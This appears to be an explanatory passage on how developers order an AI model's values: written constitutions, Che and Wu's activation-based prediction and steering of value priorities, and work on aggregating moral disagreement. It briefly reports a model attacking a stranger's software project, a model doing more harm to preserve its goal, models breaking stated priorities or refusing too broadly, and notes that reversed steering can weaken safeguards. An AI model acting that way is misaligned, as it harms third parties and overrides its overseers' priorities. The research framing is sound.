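Developers can also state the ordering of values in words. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents about how their models should behave. For the experiments in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) wrote a constitution of 26 clauses covering ten values. Ten clauses explain the values, and 12 state which of two values takes priority, such as avoiding harm over completing the user's task. The other four contain exceptions and overriding rules. For example, users may disclose their own private information but not other people's, and the model must never give instructions that enable serious physical harm.

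Che and Wu tested how far such priorities control a model by keeping a request the same and reversing the priority. In one request, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest above the front door that night. They instructed the model either to prevent harm, even if its answer was less complete, or to give the fully useful answer, even at some risk. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each of the two values.

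The models did not always follow the stated priority. For three of the 16 pairs of values (honesty and wellbeing, harmlessness and privacy, and wellbeing and privacy), Che and Wu could largely predict whether several of the models would break a priority just from which value was ranked first. A model that favoured the same value whatever its instructions would produce this pattern, since it would obey the priority when that value came first and break it when the other did. Che and Wu used this result only to choose which pairs to study further, so it is a rough guide to how well the models obey priorities.

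Some conflicts also produced no clear winner. When both values were protective, such as honesty and privacy, fewer than half of the replies from the Qwen2.5 models preserved one value at least 15 points better than the other. The remaining replies may have served both values, so that no priority was needed, or neither.

A written instruction can still have a large effect. In AISI's replays of Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project, an explicit order not to attack nearly always stopped the model, though factual clarifications had not. But that order named the exact act the model was about to commit. Developers writing a constitution in advance must rely on general terms, which the model has to interpret. A model may also apply a rule too broadly, for example by refusing to help people get around unjust rules.

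### Adjusting priorities inside the model

Che and Wu's main aim was to find priorities in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each pair of values, they looked for a pattern of activations that predicted which value the reply would favour. They then extracted one axis that these patterns had in common and gave each value a number, λ, called its *loading*. In the simplest version of the method, the predicted margin of value *i* over value *j* is:

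margin = (λᵢ − λⱼ) × *z*

Here *z* is the position of the current activations on the shared axis. If privacy has a loading of 0.4 and autonomy −0.2, privacy should outweigh autonomy by 1.2 when *z* is 2, and autonomy should outweigh privacy by 0.6 when *z* is −1. The loadings stay the same across requests but *z* changes, so the method predicts how the model will resolve a particular conflict rather than revealing a fixed ranking.

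Because each value has its own loading, Che and Wu could predict the outcome of a conflict between two values without training on that pair. They measured how often the method gave a reply that broke the stated priority a higher risk score than one that kept it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average scores for the five models ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The method worked best when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy, and less well when both were protective. The shared axis therefore seems to capture mainly whether a model will do what the user wants or protect someone.

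When trained on examples from the same pair, the method could predict violations before the model started its reply, with scores of 0.79 to 0.88. A simple classifier that used only the text scored 0.68 to 0.70. A developer could use the method's predictions to hold back a reply or send it to a person for review.

Che and Wu also changed the activations directly, a method called *steering*. In Qwen2.5-7B, they pushed the activations first towards one value and then towards the other, using directions they worked out without examples of that pair. On average, this moved the difference between the two values' scores by 42.8 points. Directions fitted to the pair itself moved it by 59.0 points and random directions by 3.2. Strong pushes made the replies less coherent.

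Steering could improve the test for the source of an error because it avoids the unintended hint that a written instruction about the client's health can give, but steering might still change what the model believes.

The method is also imprecise. In 86% of comparisons, a direction taken from one pair of values shifted the outcome for a different pair by more than 10 points. A developer who wanted an assistant to care more about privacy could therefore also change how it handled honesty or harm. With only ten pairs to learn from, the method predicted the direction between honesty and privacy backwards in 88% of repeated analyses of one model's data. Adding data from six more pairs made it more reliable.

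Che and Wu warn that steering can weaken safeguards or make a model favour harmful or privacy-invading replies. Reversing the steering that makes a model more protective makes it less protective, so anyone who can alter the activations of a model with public weights could use the method for harm. The evidence that steering works comes from a single small model. The researchers wrote the test requests themselves and used another model as the judge.

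### Whose ordering to install

None of these methods can decide which ordering is right. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks how a machine should decide when the people it affects disagree about morality, and distinguishes three approaches:

- **Moral solutions** apply a moral theory or principle, such as utilitarianism or human rights, and largely ignore who believes what.
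- **Compromise solutions** combine people's views by a fair procedure, such as a vote.
- **Epistemic solutions** treat people's views as evidence about what is really right, and hedge between the possibilities.

The right approach to non-moral disagreements is usually obvious. If two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, the machine should treat their opinions as evidence. If one wants to ski on holiday and the other wants to snorkel, there is no truth to find and they need a compromise. Moral disagreement might call for either approach, even if there are moral facts.

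The choice of method can change what a machine does. Suppose 55% of the people affected by the home-care assistant would give autonomy a weight of 0.6, the other 45% would give it 0.3, and the probability of danger is 0.9. Under a majority vote, the assistant respects the refusal. Under an epistemic solution, it might give the majority's view a 55% chance of being right and the minority's 45%, then use those chances to average the scores. Respecting the refusal then scores 0.55 × 0.64 + 0.45 × 0.37 = 0.519, and calling a nurse scores 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.535. The assistant calls a nurse because the two actions' scores differ more under the minority's view (by 0.33) than under the majority's (by 0.24).

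If the assistant compromised by averaging everyone's weights instead of counting votes, autonomy would get a weight of 0.465 and calling a nurse would again win, 0.535 to 0.519. In this example, how the assistant combines views matters more than whether the designer regards them as evidence or as interests to balance.

Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest because a designer who picks one theory may pick the wrong one, and principles that everyone accepts will not settle every case. She thinks the choice between compromise and epistemic solutions should depend on *moral risk*, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and how much would be lost. For example, a vote based on what people buy on Amazon may be riskier than a careful study of moral philosophers' views, but better information about the voters could make the vote less risky than the study.

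Minimising moral risk is a sensible aim, but people who disagree about values will also disagree about the risks. Those who give autonomy a weight of 0.3 think it is worse to leave the client in danger, while those who give it 0.6 think it is worse to overrule her. Robinson accepts that designers must make some contested moral choices, and that how to identify and weigh the risks remains an open question.

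Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, show how much a machine's decision can depend on the way it combines its values. In their example, an automated moderator must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph of a naked child that documents the horrors of war. Removing it rates favourably for protecting children and unfavourably for preserving history. Keeping it rates unfavourably for protecting children but favourably for both preserving history and public access. With the same facts and ratings, keeping the photograph wins by two to one if the machine counts favourable ratings, but both options are ruled out if any unfavourable rating can veto an option.

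Baum and Slavkovik argue that asking the public only moves such choices, because someone must still decide who has a say, how to record their views and which procedure to use. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining people's rankings can satisfy every condition on a short list of plausible ones. Some decisions may also belong to one person. If someone wants her own phone to block all nudity, a survey of other users seems irrelevant, and the home-care client might say the same about her medicine. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject public input, but they want designers to state the moral assumptions behind a procedure and keep it open to challenge and revision.

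### When the remedy does not fit the error

Even with an agreed ordering of values, a remedy for one kind of error can fail or do harm when developers apply it to the other. Suppose they train an assistant with an autonomy weight of 0.6 to phone the pharmacy whenever a prescription looks out of date. The call will take time and reduce privacy without changing anything, because this assistant respects the refusal whatever it learns. More facts can also make an agent with badly ordered values more harmful. Qwen2.5, for example, did more harm once it knew which action would save its goal. An agent prone to motivated reasoning may find grounds to dismiss whatever it learns.

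Training an agent to ask questions can even reinforce a bad ordering of values. If developers replaced Delphi's verdicts with this assistant's own, asking about the danger would earn no reward because neither answer would change the verdict, and the assistant would learn not to ask about it.

Correcting values when the problem is missing information can do more lasting damage. The assistant with the correct weights puts the probability of danger at 0.1 because it never saw the hospital's letter. A developer who thinks it cares too little about health might keep lowering its autonomy weight until, just below 0.09, it calls a nurse. The assistant now handles the test case correctly, but it will also overrule any client whose missed dose it thinks has at least a 10% chance of being dangerous.

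The robot at the bridge could learn the wrong lesson in the same way. Suppose it has not yet learned which reason takes priority, and it mistakes a floating log for a drowning person. It moves onto the bridge to attempt a rescue and pushes someone into the water. A human judge who saw that it was a log tells the robot it should have waited because someone was on the bridge. The judge is right, but the robot responds by ranking waiting above rescue. The next time someone blocks its way to a person who really is drowning, it will wait.
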